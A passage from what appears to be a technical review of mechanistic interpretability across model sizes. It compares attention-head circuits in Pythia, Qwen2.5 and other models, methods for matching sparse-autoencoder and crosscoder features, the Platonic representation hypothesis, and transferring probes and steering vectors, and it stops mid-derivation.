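To find circuits, Tigges and colleagues used edge attribution patching with integrated gradients (EAP-IG). This method uses gradients to estimate how much the output would change if each connection carried the signal from an altered sentence. It is practical for large models because the number of passes through the model doesn't depend on the number of connections. They kept the smallest set of high-scoring connections that preserved at least 80% of the model's performance. They did this at many points during training for Pythia models from 70 million to 2.8 billion parameters. The tasks were IOI, choosing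 "he" or "she", completing a span of years with a later year, and matching a verb to its subject.

They then checked whether each model still carried out the three steps of the IOI circuit. For this they used path patching, which changes a head's output only along chosen routes and keeps the other heads fixed. The score for each step is

$$\text{score} = \frac{\text{effect of the heads with the expected role}}{\text{effect of all heads that could influence that step}}$$

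If name movers and copy suppression heads account for 70% of all the heads' direct effect on the logits, for example, the last step scores 70%. In Pythia models from 160M to 2.8B, scores were generally above 50% for every step and above 70% for the last one. They stayed fairly level once the circuit had formed. (Pythia-70M never learns the task.)

The heads themselves changed roles during training. In Pythia-160M, head 6 of layer 4 became a name mover after about 4 billion tokens and abruptly stopped being one at about 30 billion. Another head helped with the years task by raising the logit of the next item in a sequence, such as "Friday" after "Thursday". It lost this ability near the end of training, just as a head in the last layer was getting better at it, and the model's performance hardly changed. A head's position is therefore not a reliable guide to its function, even in the same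 model later in training, but a description of the circuit's steps can remain accurate.

The circuits generally matched, with some exceptions. The circuits in larger Pythia models include duplicate-token heads, but the one in Pythia-160M does not. All of these models detect the repeated name, but someone who had studied only Pythia-160M would have missed one of the ways the larger models do it.

Copy suppression heads have the same general function in GPT-2 small and Pythia, which is to suppress names that are already likely, but their effect on the task differs between the two model families. In GPT-2 small they hurt performance by lowering the right name's logit, while in Pythia they mostly lower the wrong name's logit and so help. Anyone who used GPT-2 small to predict the effect of removing these heads from Pythia would get the direction wrong.

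The study could also have missed differences that its scores don't capture. If heads with the expected role account for 55% of the effect on a step, the other 45% comes from heads without a known role, which could be doing something quite different in a larger model. The criteria for having a role were sometimes loose. A name mover had to score above 10% on a test of copying, while a head that detects repetition needed only an above-average score and a manual check. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that such thresholds can be arbitrary, but argue that using the same ones everywhere makes the comparison fair.

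Circuits also tended to be bigger in bigger models. The correlation between model size and the number of components in the circuit was 0.6 for pronouns, 0.72 for IOI and for verbs, and 0.9 for years. With so few model sizes, a correlation of 0.6 is weak evidence. Tigges and colleagues think larger models have more heads in the same role rather than more specialised ones. If so, removing a single name mover should reduce performance less in a large model than in a small one, even when both follow the same steps.

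The paper cautions that its results may not generalize. All the models come from one family, and all but the weakest ended up about equally good at the tasks. Harder tasks, which allow more algorithms, might give different results. It is difficult to avoid simple tasks, because a comparison across sizes needs a task that the small model can do, and the large model is unlikely to solve such a task in a new way.

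### Pythia compared with Qwen2.5

Circuits do not always match as closely in models outside the Pythia family. *Pattern Selectivity is Not Task-Causal Structure* (2026) compares several models of about one billion parameters and reports that even the type of attention pattern that carries the causal signal on IOI differs between them, which size can't explain.

Venkatesh compared three Pythia models with three Qwen2.5 models on IOI, induction and recall of facts such as the capital of France. The main measure was how many heads had to be removed, starting with the most important, to do 80% of the possible damage:

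| Model | IOI | Induction | Facts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia-160M | 5 | more than 20 | 135 |
| Pythia-1.4B | 2 | 22 | 50 |
| Pythia-6.9B | 3 | 28 | 93 |
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 1 | 6 | 1 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1 | 6 | 1 |

Model family predicts these numbers much better than model size does. Venkatesh attributes this to how the models implement attention. An attention head matches a query against keys to find relevant tokens, then copies information from their values. Each head in Pythia has its own query, key and value weights, whereas Qwen2.5 uses grouped-query attention, in which several heads share keys and values.

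This sharing also complicates the comparison. Qwen2.5-1.5B has 12 query heads in each layer but only two sets of keys and values, so removing one set disables six heads (seven in the 0.5B and 7B models). Venkatesh notes that one ablation removes a whole row of heads, but still counts it as one. If we count query heads instead, Qwen2.5 loses six or seven on IOI, more than the two to five that Pythia loses. Counting this way could also remove the gap on induction, but the gap on facts is too large for that.

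Other differences between the families could also explain the results. Venkatesh acknowledges that Pythia and Qwen2.5 have different training data, tokenizers and training recipes, and that isolating the effect of attention would require matched models that differ only in attention. The factual recall test also used different prompts, with Pythia completing sentences and Qwen2.5 answering questions. Whatever the reason, the study still shows that results from Pythia may not hold for Qwen2.5.

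The choice of inputs sometimes mattered more than model size. Pythia-6.9B needed 93 removals on the facts that all three Pythia models knew, but only four on the larger set of facts that it knew. The choice of measure matters too. Tigges and colleagues found that IOI circuits in Pythia grow with model size, while in Venkatesh's table the number of removals falls from five to two and then rises to three. These findings are compatible because a circuit can have many parts and still depend heavily on two of them.

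Two studies disagree about induction in Pythia-160M. Venkatesh found that the model did worse than chance on repeated random tokens and concluded that it has no working induction circuit, although one of its heads attends to the right place. Tigges and colleagues had found working induction heads in the model's IOI circuit. The studies used different prompts and tests, but it isn't clear which difference explains the disagreement.

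Within Qwen2.5, Venkatesh reports a sudden change between 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. The most important head for recalling facts is in layer 4 of the 0.5B model but in layer 0, the first layer, of the 1.5B and 7B models. Removing layer 0's attention cuts accuracy by 36% in the 0.5B model, 97% in the 1.5B model and 93% in the 7B model. On IOI, the most important heads move from the last layer to layer 0 over the same range. Someone who used the 0.5B model to decide where to look for these heads in the 7B model would have looked in the wrong layer.

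However, the paper contradicts itself about how many ablations it takes to break factual recall in the 0.5B model. One passage gives the number as eight, but the table and another sentence in the same section give it as one. If eight is right, the circuit became more concentrated as model size increased, whereas if one is right, it was already concentrated and only its location changed.

### Whether layer 0 is part of the circuit

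Every later layer builds on what layer 0 adds to the residual stream, so removing heads there may damage the whole model rather than a circuit for one task. As a control, Venkatesh removed a random head from the middle layers, which did no harm. This shows that the task doesn't depend on every head, but it doesn't show that the heads in layer 0 are specific to the task.

Venkatesh's own tables suggest that the most important heads are not specific to one task. In Qwen2.5-1.5B, the most important heads for IOI are heads 6 to 10 of layer 0, and the most important one for facts is head 6. These heads all belong to one group, which shares a single set of keys and values. In the 7B model, the most important heads are 1 to 5 for IOI and 0 for facts, which also belong to one group. In each model, then, removing heads from the same group ruins both tasks, although choosing between two names in a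 sentence has little to do with remembering capitals.

Other researchers have found similar heads. *Compressed Sensing for Capability Localization in Large Language Models* (2026) describes "universal heads" in several Llama models and two Qwen models, usually in the first or second layer. Removing them harms many unrelated abilities. One model without them answered every programming question with a function that tests for prime numbers. At least one universal head attends almost entirely to the marker at the start of the text, which suggests a general role.

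Removing other heads from the same layers is a better control, but it can still leave the question open. Huang (2026), in *When Do Attention-Head Ablations Support Causal Claims?*, gave GPT-2 small four random words, repeated the first three, and measured how strongly the model predicted the fourth. Of the five heads whose removal did the most harm, three were in layer 0 and one was in layer 1. On new examples, removing one of the five lowered the log-probability of the correct word by 0.412 on average, compared with 0.029 for random heads and 0.051 for other heads from the same layers. None of 1,000 random sets did as much harm.

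Huang then checked whether the five heads mattered more for copying than for arithmetic. The difference was 0.139, and about 8% of random sets of heads showed a difference at least as large. In a bigger repeat, the difference fell to 0.056, which 27% of random sets matched. The heads were clearly important, but the results didn't clearly show that they were specific to copying. In DistilGPT2, a version of GPT-2 with half as many layers, the same procedure found heads that were specific to copying. A researcher who had tested only the smaller model would have been wrong to expect the same result in the larger one.

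### Circuits that recur in every task

Specificity is the degree to which removing a circuit harms its own task more than other tasks. Li and Subramani measured it in five models with two to four billion parameters, from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. Their six tasks included IOI, addition, logic and school science questions. They also measured whether a circuit is consistent, meaning that the same parts matter across examples of a task.

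For each of 1,000 examples, they ranked a model's components by importance and kept the top 10%. Call this set $C_i$ for example $i$. The circuit for the task, $S$, contains every component that appears in at least half of these sets. Reuse is the average share of an example's components that belong to the task's circuit:

$$\text{reuse} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \frac{|S \cap C_i|}{|C_i|}$$

To measure specificity, they removed each task's circuit and tested the model on all six tasks. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the loss of accuracy on task $A$ after removing the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap for $A$ is

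$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

Suppose removing the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 points, and removing each of the other five circuits lowers it by 58 points on average. The gap is only two points, so the "addition circuit" is barely specific to addition.

Li and Subramani did all this twice, once with heads and MLP blocks as the parts and once with individual neurons inside the MLP blocks. They also used two methods of ranking, EAP-IG and a related method called relevance patching (RelP):

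| | Heads and MLP blocks | Neurons |
|---|---|---|
| Median reuse, EAP-IG | 88.6% | 3.9% |
| Median reuse, RelP | 78.4% | 4.5% |
| Specificity gap, EAP-IG | 0.7 points | 29.4 points |
| Specificity gap, RelP | 5.4 points | 26.8 points |

The trade-off between coarse and fine descriptions also appears in Li and Subramani's results. Circuits made of heads and MLP blocks were consistent across examples of a task but not specific to it, since they also fit other tasks. Circuits made of neurons were specific to the task but changed from example to example. Using learned features instead of neurons in one Gemma model gave nearly the same specificity and only slightly more consistency. The results also held when Li and Subramani replaced activations with averages instead of zeros.

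This is partly because the coarse circuits consist largely of MLP blocks. Gemma 2 2B has 234 components, of which 26 are MLP blocks. The top 10% is about 24 components, and under EAP-IG nearly all of them were MLP blocks on every task, so any two such circuits are almost certain to overlap. They also leave very few MLP blocks for a random control with the same mix of components, which makes it hard to tell how much worse than chance the damage was. In Llama-3.2-3B, the circuits for all six tasks shared 17 components, 14 of them MLP blocks. One of the three shared heads attends mostly to the start of the text, much like a universal head.

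Components that belonged to only one of two tasks' circuits usually weren't specific to that task. The exception was addition, where removing the components found only in its circuit reduced accuracy by 95% on addition and by 25% on other tasks. Removing the neurons that recur in IOI did not reduce accuracy on IOI at all, so neuron-level specificity doesn't hold for every task either.

If the IOI circuits in a small and a large model both consist mainly of parts that every task needs, the circuits will look alike even if the models solve IOI differently. A useful check would be whether the large model's IOI circuit resembles the small model's IOI circuit more than it resembles the small model's addition circuit. Li and Subramani studied only models with up to about four billion parameters, and they suggest that larger models may have room for more separate circuits, in which case the lack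 of specificity would not carry over to larger models.

The two ranking methods, EAP-IG and RelP, often disagreed about which components mattered, and the choice of method made more difference than the choice of task. Li and Subramani measured the overlap between two circuits as the number of components in both divided by the number in either. The EAP-IG and RelP circuits for the same task in the same model had an average overlap of only 0.23, while the EAP-IG circuits for two different tasks had an average overlap of 0.56.

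### Predicting the large model's circuit

Shao and colleagues tried to predict which components matter in a large model from those that matter in a small one. They write the importance of each component in the small model as a list of scores $\mathbf{s}_S$ and multiply it by a matrix $W$ to get predicted scores for the large one:

$$\hat{\mathbf{s}}_L = \mathbf{s}_S W$$

To learn $W$, they run the large model with a mixture of activations from a normal prompt and an altered one, using more of the normal activation for components with higher predicted scores. They adjust $W$ to keep the model's output close to normal while giving high scores to as few components as possible. In the strictest test, they learn $W$ on five tasks and use it to predict the circuit for a sixth.

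A predicted circuit's score measures how much of the model's performance the circuit preserves, averaged over circuits of different sizes. An untrained $W$ scores 0.25. On a multiple-choice task, the best predictions from Llama-3 1B to 3B scored 0.48, about the same as the 0.47 for a circuit found directly in the 3B model. The best predictions scored well below the directly found circuits in the other two pairs, with 0.51 compared to 1.02 from Llama-3 1B to 8B, and 0.30 compared to 1.07 from Qwen2.5-0.5B to 1.5B.

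Shao and colleagues describe these results as recovering 103% of the direct circuit's score for the 3B model, 50% for Llama-3 8B and 28% for Qwen2.5. But an untrained matrix would already recover 23% for Qwen2.5. Measured as a share of the direct circuit's improvement over the untrained matrix, the recovery is about 34% for Llama-3 8B and 6% for Qwen2.5. The 3B result is also high partly because the direct method did much worse on that model than on the 8B model.

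In one control, a fixed map that paired layers by relative depth did no better than the untrained matrix, so position alone was not enough to find the counterparts. In another, shuffling the small model's scores before applying the learned matrix usually brought the result close to 0.25, as expected if the small model's circuit matters. But on one set of science questions, the result was still 0.40 with shuffled scores, compared with 0.47 with the real ones. In that case the matrix had apparently learned which parts of the large model are generally important, and the small model's circuit added little.

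Learning $W$ also requires experiments on the large model. The method could save work on later tasks, but no one can use it to predict a circuit in a model they can't examine.

### What to control for

Researchers should use the same method on both models, because two methods' results for one task can differ more than one method's results for two tasks. Implementation details also matter. Huang examined a common way of removing an attention head, which sets part of the attention layer's output to zero. The layer has already mixed its heads together by then, so this removes part of each head instead of all of one. The measured effects had a correlation of only 0.06 with the effects of removing heads correctly, and the two procedures shared none of their top five heads.

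Large and small models can also differ in how far their scores can change. GPT-2 small got 99.5% of Huang's copying examples right and none of the arithmetic ones. Its accuracy on arithmetic could not fall, and it could become much less confident at copying without making more mistakes. A large model will often be near 100% on a task where a small one isn't, so an ablation may seem to do less harm in the large model than it really does. Log-probabilities and logit differences avoid much of this problem.

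A random baseline should remove as many heads as the circuit has, from the same layers, and one random draw may not be enough. *Spectral Probe-Circuits* (2026) repeats such a control with eight more draws in models of about one billion parameters. In OLMo 1B, the results stayed within about one percentage point of each other, but in one test on Pythia 1B, they depended mainly on which heads were drawn. *Copying Before Suppression* (2026) uses 200 control sets. In one 160-million-parameter model, the chosen heads had an effect of 1.09, while no control set exceeded 0.06. The difference between the chosen heads and the controls was smaller in a second model of the same size, trained separately. The baseline should therefore be measured separately in each model.

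Specificity also needs testing in both models, on largely unrelated tasks. For Qwen2.5, this would mean removing the important group of heads in layer 0 and checking whether the model can still continue ordinary text. If it can't, we can learn little about either IOI or factual recall from removing those heads.

Backup heads can make two similar circuits look different. Bali and colleagues note that some transformers have backup circuitry that becomes active only when the main circuit is damaged, and Wang and colleagues found backup name movers in GPT-2 small. Suppose a small model has one name mover and no backups, while a large model has one name mover and two backups. Removing the name mover ruins the small model's performance but barely affects the large one's, although both rely on the same kind of head in normal use. Path patching, as Tigges and colleagues used it, reduces this problem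 because it holds the other heads fixed, so the backups can't respond. Ordinary ablation, which Venkatesh used, lets the backups respond. Researchers can also remove the main head and its backups together, but removing more heads does more general damage, so the larger set needs its own random baseline.

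## Matching features across models

Features are a finer unit of comparison than heads and MLP blocks. If a small and a large model both have a feature for "this name has occurred before", it may not matter that the two models compute it with different numbers of heads. But nobody knows in advance which directions in a model's activations are features, so researchers have to extract the features from each model before matching them.

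### Turning activations into features

The usual tool is a sparse autoencoder (SAE), a small network that researchers train on the activations of one layer. From an activation vector $\mathbf{x}$, it computes a long list of numbers, most of them zero, and then tries to rebuild $\mathbf{x}$ from the list:

$$f_i(\mathbf{x}) = \mathrm{ReLU}(\mathbf{w}_i \cdot \mathbf{x} + b_i), \qquad \hat{\mathbf{x}} = \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\mathbf{d}_i + \mathbf{c}$$

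Here $f_i(\mathbf{x})$ is how active feature $i$ is, and its decoder vector $\mathbf{d}_i$ is the feature's direction in activation space. The constants $b_i$ and $\mathbf{c}$ are offsets. The list of features is called the dictionary, and it usually has many more features than the activation vector has numbers. *Quantifying Feature Space Universality Across Large Language Models via Sparse Autoencoders* (Lan, Torr and colleagues, 2024) uses SAEs with 32,768 features for Pythia-70M, whose activation vectors have 512 numbers.

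Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, write the loss as

$$L = \mathbb{E}_{\mathbf{x}}\Big[\|\mathbf{x} - \hat{\mathbf{x}}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(\mathbf{x})\,\|\mathbf{d}_i\|\Big]$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is a penalty that keeps most features at zero, and $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty includes the length of $\mathbf{d}_i$ because training could otherwise reduce it without changing the reconstruction, by halving every activation and doubling every decoder vector. Many newer SAEs have no such penalty and keep only the $k$ most active features for each token, a method called TopK.

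If training goes well, each feature responds to one recognisable thing, such as the names of months. The features are still an approximation, and a second SAE trained on the same model will produce a somewhat different set.

### Pairing features by correlation

A feature's place in the list is as arbitrary as a head's number, so matching starts with finding out which feature goes with which. Lan and colleagues did this in 2024 as follows:

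1. Run both models on the same text and record how active every feature is at every token.
2. Pair each feature of one SAE with the feature of the other whose activations correlate with it most strongly.
3. Discard the pairs most likely to be spurious. These include features that respond most to punctuation or spaces, pairs with no keyword in common among their five most activating tokens, and cases where several features have the same partner.
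4. Compare how the decoder vectors of the remaining pairs are arranged in the two models.
5. Repeat the comparison with random pairings to see what score to expect by chance.

The second step works like this for one feature of model A and two candidates in model B, with invented activations on four tokens:

| Token | A | B, first candidate | B, second candidate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mary | 3 | 5 | 0 |
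| gave | 0 | 0 | 4 |
| John | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| milk | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Subtracting each column's average leaves (2, −1, 0, −1) for A and (3, −2, 1, −2) for the first candidate. The correlation is the sum of their products divided by the square root of the product of their sums of squares:

$$r = \frac{6 + 2 + 0 + 2}{\sqrt{6 \times 18}} \approx 0.96$$

The correlation with the second candidate is $-4/\sqrt{6 \times 12}$, or about −0.47, so A's feature is matched to the first. The first candidate's larger activations don't affect the result, because correlation doesn't depend on scale.

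For the fourth step, Lan and colleagues used two measures. Singular value canonical correlation analysis (SVCCA) measures how well linear transformations can line up the two sets of decoder vectors. Representational similarity analysis (RSA), which is stricter, checks whether the distances between pairs of features rank in the same order in both models. For example, if the features for "king" and "queen" are close in one model, they should be close in the other.

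The pair with the largest difference in size was Gemma-2-2B and Gemma-2-9B. Layer 11 of the smaller model and layer 21 of the larger had an SVCCA score of 0.70, compared with 0.009 for random pairings. Their RSA score was only 0.195, though random pairings scored almost zero. Middle layers generally matched best, both here and between Pythia-70M and Pythia-160M, while the first layer of each model never matched anything significantly. Two 8-billion-parameter Llama models, compared at a late layer, scored 0.3 on SVCCA.

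Lan and colleagues also compared groups of features that respond to related words. These are some of the SVCCA scores, with the average for shuffled pairs in brackets:

| Group | Pythia-70M and 160M | Gemma-1-2B and Gemma-2-2B |
|---|---|---|
| Time | 0.59 (0.05) | 0.46 (0.06) |
| Calendar | 0.65 (0.07) | 0.54 (0.07) |
| Countries | 0.72 (0.14) | 0.39 (0.17) |
| Emotions | 0.83 (0.15) | 0.60 (0.12) |

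Only the result for countries in Gemma could easily be due to chance (p = 0.07). Scores aren't comparable across groups, because shuffled pairs score higher in small groups and the groups differ in size. In Pythia, for example, the emotions group has 24 features and the time group has 228.

The models clearly have something in common, but these scores describe a minority of their features. The filters typically kept about 20% of the pairs, and only 7% for the Llama models. Lan and colleagues also report that removing the punctuation features raised the scores considerably. The gap between the two measures means that a linear transformation can line up many of the paired features, but the models differ a good deal more in which features lie close together.

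### One dictionary for several models

Instead of extracting two lists and matching them afterwards, researchers can train a single dictionary on both models. Lindsey, Templeton and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse Crosscoders for Cross-Layer Features and Model Diffing*, introduced the crosscoder for this purpose. Each feature has one activation, computed from both models' activations together, but a separate decoder vector for each model:

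$$L = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_m \|\mathbf{x}^m - \hat{\mathbf{x}}^m\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i \sum_m \|\mathbf{d}_i^m\|\Big]$$

where $m$ runs over the models. The lengths of the decoder vectors show which model a feature belongs to:

$$R_i = \frac{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\|}{\|\mathbf{d}_i^A\| + \|\mathbf{d}_i^B\|}$$

A feature is shared if its $R_i$ is near 0.5, exclusive to model A if it is near 1, and exclusive to model B if it is near 0. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues put the cut-offs for exclusive features at 0.95 and 0.05. Lindsey and colleagues compared Claude 3 Sonnet with the base model it was fine-tuned from, using a million features, and found between four and five thousand exclusive to each. Nearly all the shared features pointed in similar directions in the two models, but a few thousand pointed in unrelated or even opposed directions. The researchers suspect that the fine-tuned model uses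 these old concepts in new ways.

Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) showed in *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* that the loss can make a shared feature look exclusive to one model. Suppose both models have a feature for refusing a request, with an activation of 1 and decoder vectors of length 1. As one shared feature, it adds 1 × (1 + 1) = 2 to the penalty. As two exclusive features, one for each model, it adds 1 + 1 = 2. The penalty is the same, so training does little to favor the correct description. The penalty can also shrink a feature's decoder vector for one model to zero when the feature is only weaker in that model. Minder and colleagues measured how well the 3,176 features that seemed exclusive to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B each explained the base model's activations, and found that most were not exclusive. Replacing the penalty with a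 form of TopK largely solved the problem.

There is also an opposite bias toward shared features when the dictionary is too small for everything the models represent, because each shared feature reduces the error in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues found that the exclusive features that are still learned are active about ten times as often as shared ones, and that many respond to a mixture of unrelated things.

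Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, avoid the competition by reserving part of the dictionary for each model. They compared Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with Qwen3-8B and found, for example, a feature for alignment with the Chinese Communist Party in Qwen and one for American exceptionalism in Llama. In tests on synthetic data, their method recovered more of the truly exclusive concepts but usually also produced more false positives. That trade-off is sensible for a safety audit, but the method is unsuitable for measuring how much two models share, because the researcher sets the number of exclusive features in advance.

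Thasarathan, Forsyth and colleagues (2025), in *Universal Sparse Autoencoders*, took feature sharing further. At each training step, their method picks one model at random, computes features from that model's activations alone, and uses those features to reconstruct the activations of every model. They applied it to three vision models.

Ognev, Vasson and colleagues (2026) adapted the idea to language models in *SharedSAE*. They trained one dictionary of 32,768 features on Qwen3-1.7B, Llama-3.2-1B, OLMo-2-1B and Gemma-3-1B. In half of the training steps, all four models jointly determined which 128 features were active, and in the other half, one model did so alone. The dictionary then works on a single model, and it explains 96.6% as much of the variance as SAEs trained separately for each model.

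Ognev and colleagues count a feature as used by a model if that model, taken on its own, selects it for at least 0.1% of tokens. On 100,000 tokens, all four models used 10,776 features, two or three models used 1,650, and only one used 1,144. The remaining 19,000 or so were too rare to count. Many features seemed exclusive to one model only because the sample was small. Of those that seemed exclusive on the first 20,000 tokens, only 22% still did on 100,000. When they examined the most doubtful cases without the selection step, they found 24 features to which only one model responded, 21 of them in Gemma.

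The median correlation between models was 0.79 when each model selected features alone, compared with 0.43 for separately trained SAEs matched afterwards using Lan and colleagues' approach. But the training loss rewards the shared dictionary for reconstructing one model from another's features, so the high correlation partly reflects the training objective. The experiment is better evidence that four models can share a dictionary with little disadvantage than that they would have learned the same features separately.

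Similarly, *One Adapter Pair per Model* (Kim, Mun and Han, 2026) used fitted linear maps to bring several models' activations into a common space and trained one SAE there. For each of 590 features, it compared the inputs that activated the feature most strongly in different models. The median overlap (inputs in both sets divided by inputs in either) was 0.57.

### Whether larger models converge

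SharedSAE has no results on scale, since its four models are all of similar size. Lindsey and colleagues, however, trained a crosscoder on ten evenly spaced layers from each of three models of increasing size, then looked for groups of layers that tend to share features. When they set the number of groups to four, one group covered the early layers of all three models and another covered the later layers. The middle layers of the two larger models formed a third group, and those of the smallest model formed the fourth. Lindsey and colleagues suggest that new kinds of representation appear in the middle layers as models grow. They call the analysis very preliminary, and a different number of groups might have divided the layers differently.

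This seems to conflict with Lan and colleagues, who found the best matches in the middle layers. Both findings can be right, because they scored only the features that had passed their filters. The middle layers of a larger model could contain good counterparts for a fifth of the smaller model's features, along with many features that the smaller model lacks.

The question of convergence is older than SAEs. Lindsey and colleagues trace it to work by Yixuan Li and colleagues on "convergent learning", which found neurons with similar behaviour in separately trained networks. In 2024, Gurnee and colleagues used correlations between pairs of neurons in GPT-2 models and found evidence that some neurons are universal, meaning that they respond to the same inputs in each model.

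The boldest claim is the Platonic representation hypothesis, which Huh and colleagues proposed in 2024. It holds that as networks become more capable, their representations converge on a common statistical model of reality, even when some are trained on images and others on text. Their evidence was that similarity scores between models rise with capability. These scores compare whole representations rather than individual features. To compute one such score, researchers list the inputs that each model places nearest to a given input and count how many appear on both lists.

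Gröger and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, objected that similarity scores can rise with model size for reasons unrelated to convergence. One is that researchers often report the best score over all pairs of layers. A 6-layer and a 12-layer model have 72 pairs, while two 32-layer models have 1,024, so the best score tends to be higher by chance. Gröger and colleagues corrected for this by calculating what the scores would be if the inputs were shuffled. After the correction, according to *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026), the upward trend largely disappeared for SVCCA and other measures that compare representations as a whole, but remained for measures based on nearest neighbours. Larger models increasingly agree on which inputs are close to each other, but not on how close they are.

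Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, replied that the correction may have removed the trend because it was applied to a maximum over layers. They consider it an open question whether whole representations converge.

Even if the hypothesis is right, it is of limited help to someone studying small models. If representations converge as models grow, two large models should resemble each other more than either resembles a small one.

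### What can fake or hide a match

Two SAEs trained on the same layer of the same model differ if they start from different random weights. Lan and colleagues trained two on Pythia-70M and got an average SVCCA score of 0.376 between matching layers, whereas an SAE compared with itself scores close to 1. For two SAEs on Qwen3, Ognev and colleagues found a median correlation of 0.77 between best matches, compared with 0.45 between different models. The baseline for the 0.45 should therefore be 0.77 rather than 1, because part of the apparent difference between models comes from the SAEs.

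**Dictionary size and splitting.** One SAE may use several features to represent what another represents with one. Suppose the first model's SAE has a single feature for names, with an activation of 3 on "Mary" and "John" and 0 on "gave" and "milk", while the second model's SAE has one feature for "Mary" and another for "John". The names feature then correlates at only 0.58 with each of them, although both models respond to the same words. If the "Mary" and "John" features are both matched to the names feature, the filter for repeated partners catches them. SharedSAE contains two features for the word "United".

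Absorption is a related problem. If a dictionary has both a general feature for names and a specific one for "Mary", the general feature may not activate on "Mary" because the specific one already covers it. The general feature's activations then have a gap that its counterpart in another model lacks. Lan and colleagues varied dictionary size and saw no clear trend in the scores, but they did not test for splitting or absorption.

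A larger dictionary also makes false matches more likely, because each feature has more candidates. Rare features are the most likely to be falsely matched. If two features are each active on only one token, and it is the same token, their correlation is exactly 1. Lan and colleagues used samples of about 30,000 tokens or fewer for their main comparisons, with up to 32,768 candidates per feature. Ognev and colleagues matched only features that were active at least ten times.

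With Lan and colleagues' own SAEs, trained on 100 million tokens, only 2–4% of feature pairs remained after filtering. With publicly available SAEs trained on about 8 billion tokens, 20–30% remained. A poor match between a small and a large model may therefore just mean that one of the SAEs needed more training.

SAEs find interpretable features even in transformers with random weights, though most of these features are simple and respond to a particular token. Two models' features could therefore match because the models process the same text, rather than because they learned the same things. Lan and colleagues found very little similarity between SAEs for the trained Pythia-70M and SAEs for a randomised copy, which is reassuring. Comparing two randomised models with each other would be a more direct control, since both would reflect the text and neither would have learned anything.

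Ognev and colleagues tested their dictionary on Wikipedia, which they had not used to train it. The median correlation fell only slightly, to 0.72, and they conclude that the sharing is a property of the models and not of the text. This rules out the dictionary's training text as the explanation, but not the text used to train the four models, which probably overlaps a great deal. Models trained on very different data might share less.

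**Tokenizers.** Correlation requires both models' activations at the same points in the text, but one tokenizer may keep "1989" as a single token while another splits it into "198" and "9". Lan and colleagues compared only models with the same tokenizer. Jiralerspong and Bricken developed a method for models with different tokenizers, which Ognev and colleagues extended to four models. Their procedure lengthens a short window in each model's token sequence until all the windows contain the same text, then takes each model's activation at the last token. In English text, 93% of windows needed only one token per model. The procedure failed on a few passages containing long strings of digits or scripts such as Khmer, so a comparison using text in those scripts could lose much more of it.

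### Responding alike and being used alike

A correlation compares when two features are active, but not how they affect later computation. A feature can carry accurate information that no later component uses, like the unused variable in one of the equality-task circuits. If GPT-2 small and a larger model both had a feature that was active exactly when a name is repeated, but only GPT-2 small used it, the correlation would be 1, yet ablating the feature would harm only GPT-2 small. Comparing decoder vectors has the same limitation, because they show where a feature is stored but not which later components use it.

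*The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises a similar objection to the Platonic hypothesis. It argues that some of the apparent convergence may be spurious correlation, and that researchers should examine what representations do in a task.

Ognev and colleagues measured both when features respond and how models use them. They described 90 shared features separately from each model's most activating examples, and for 88 of them all four models' examples led to the same concept. They also scored how well the descriptions predicted when a feature would be active, and these scores correlated at about 0.9 between models. Scores for whether changing a feature had the described effect correlated at only 0.37 to 0.46.

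Ognev and colleagues also strengthened each of 280 features in every model and listed the 30 tokens whose logits rose most. The median overlap between two models' lists was 0.19 for matched features and zero for mismatched ones. The true agreement is probably higher, because they compared the tokens as strings and so missed translations. A feature for geological strata, for example, promoted words such as "sedimentary" in Gemma and their Chinese equivalents in Qwen3. But some features that matched well had no such effect in any model. Features that detected month names never made a model write about months, however much the researchers strengthened them.

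## Carrying probes and steering directions from one model to another

A more direct way to test whether two models use a feature in the same way is to take a direction that changes the small model's behaviour, translate it into the large model's coordinates, and check whether it has the same effect there. If it does, the models share at least that variable, in the sense that later layers in both respond to it similarly.

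### Probes, steering vectors and stitches

A linear probe reads a property from an activation vector $\mathbf{h}$ by computing a score, $\mathbf{w} \cdot \mathbf{h} + c$. The property might be whether the model is about to give a wrong answer. A steering vector is a direction that researchers add to a model's activations to change what it does. They usually find it by subtracting one average activation from another:

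$$\mathbf{v} = \text{mean of } \mathbf{h} \text{ over } D_+ \;-\; \text{mean of } \mathbf{h} \text{ over } D_-$$

To make a model reply in German, for example, $D_+$ could be German text and $D_-$ the same text in English. While the model writes, researchers replace each activation $\mathbf{h}$ with $\mathbf{h} + \alpha\mathbf{v}/\|\mathbf{v}\|$, where $\alpha$ is the steering strength. Successful steering shows that later layers respond to the direction, while a successful probe shows only that the activations contain the information.

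Model stitching runs the early layers of one network, passes the activations through a fitted map (the stitch), and finishes with the later layers of another network. Karel Lenc and Andrea Vedaldi introduced it in 2015 for image networks. If the hybrid works, the first network's activations contain the information the second network's later layers use, in a form the map can convert.

### Fitting the map

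To fit a map, researchers run both models on the same text and record pairs of activations, $\mathbf{h}_S$ from the source model and $\mathbf{h}_T$ from the target. They choose a matrix $A$ and an offset $\mathbf{p}$ that make $A\mathbf{h}_S + \mathbf{p}$ as close as possible to $\mathbf{h}_T$ on average.

Bello, Das and colleagues (2025), in *Linear Representation Transferability Hypothesis*, explain why a good map might exist. Suppose that models trained on the same data use one universal set of features, combined into a vector $\mathbf{u}$ for each input, and that each model keeps its own linear projection of it:

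$$\mathbf{h}_S = P_S\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}_S, \qquad \mathbf{h}_T = P_T\mathbf{u} + \mathbf{b}_T$$

Solving the first equation for $\mathbf{u}$ and substituting into the second gives

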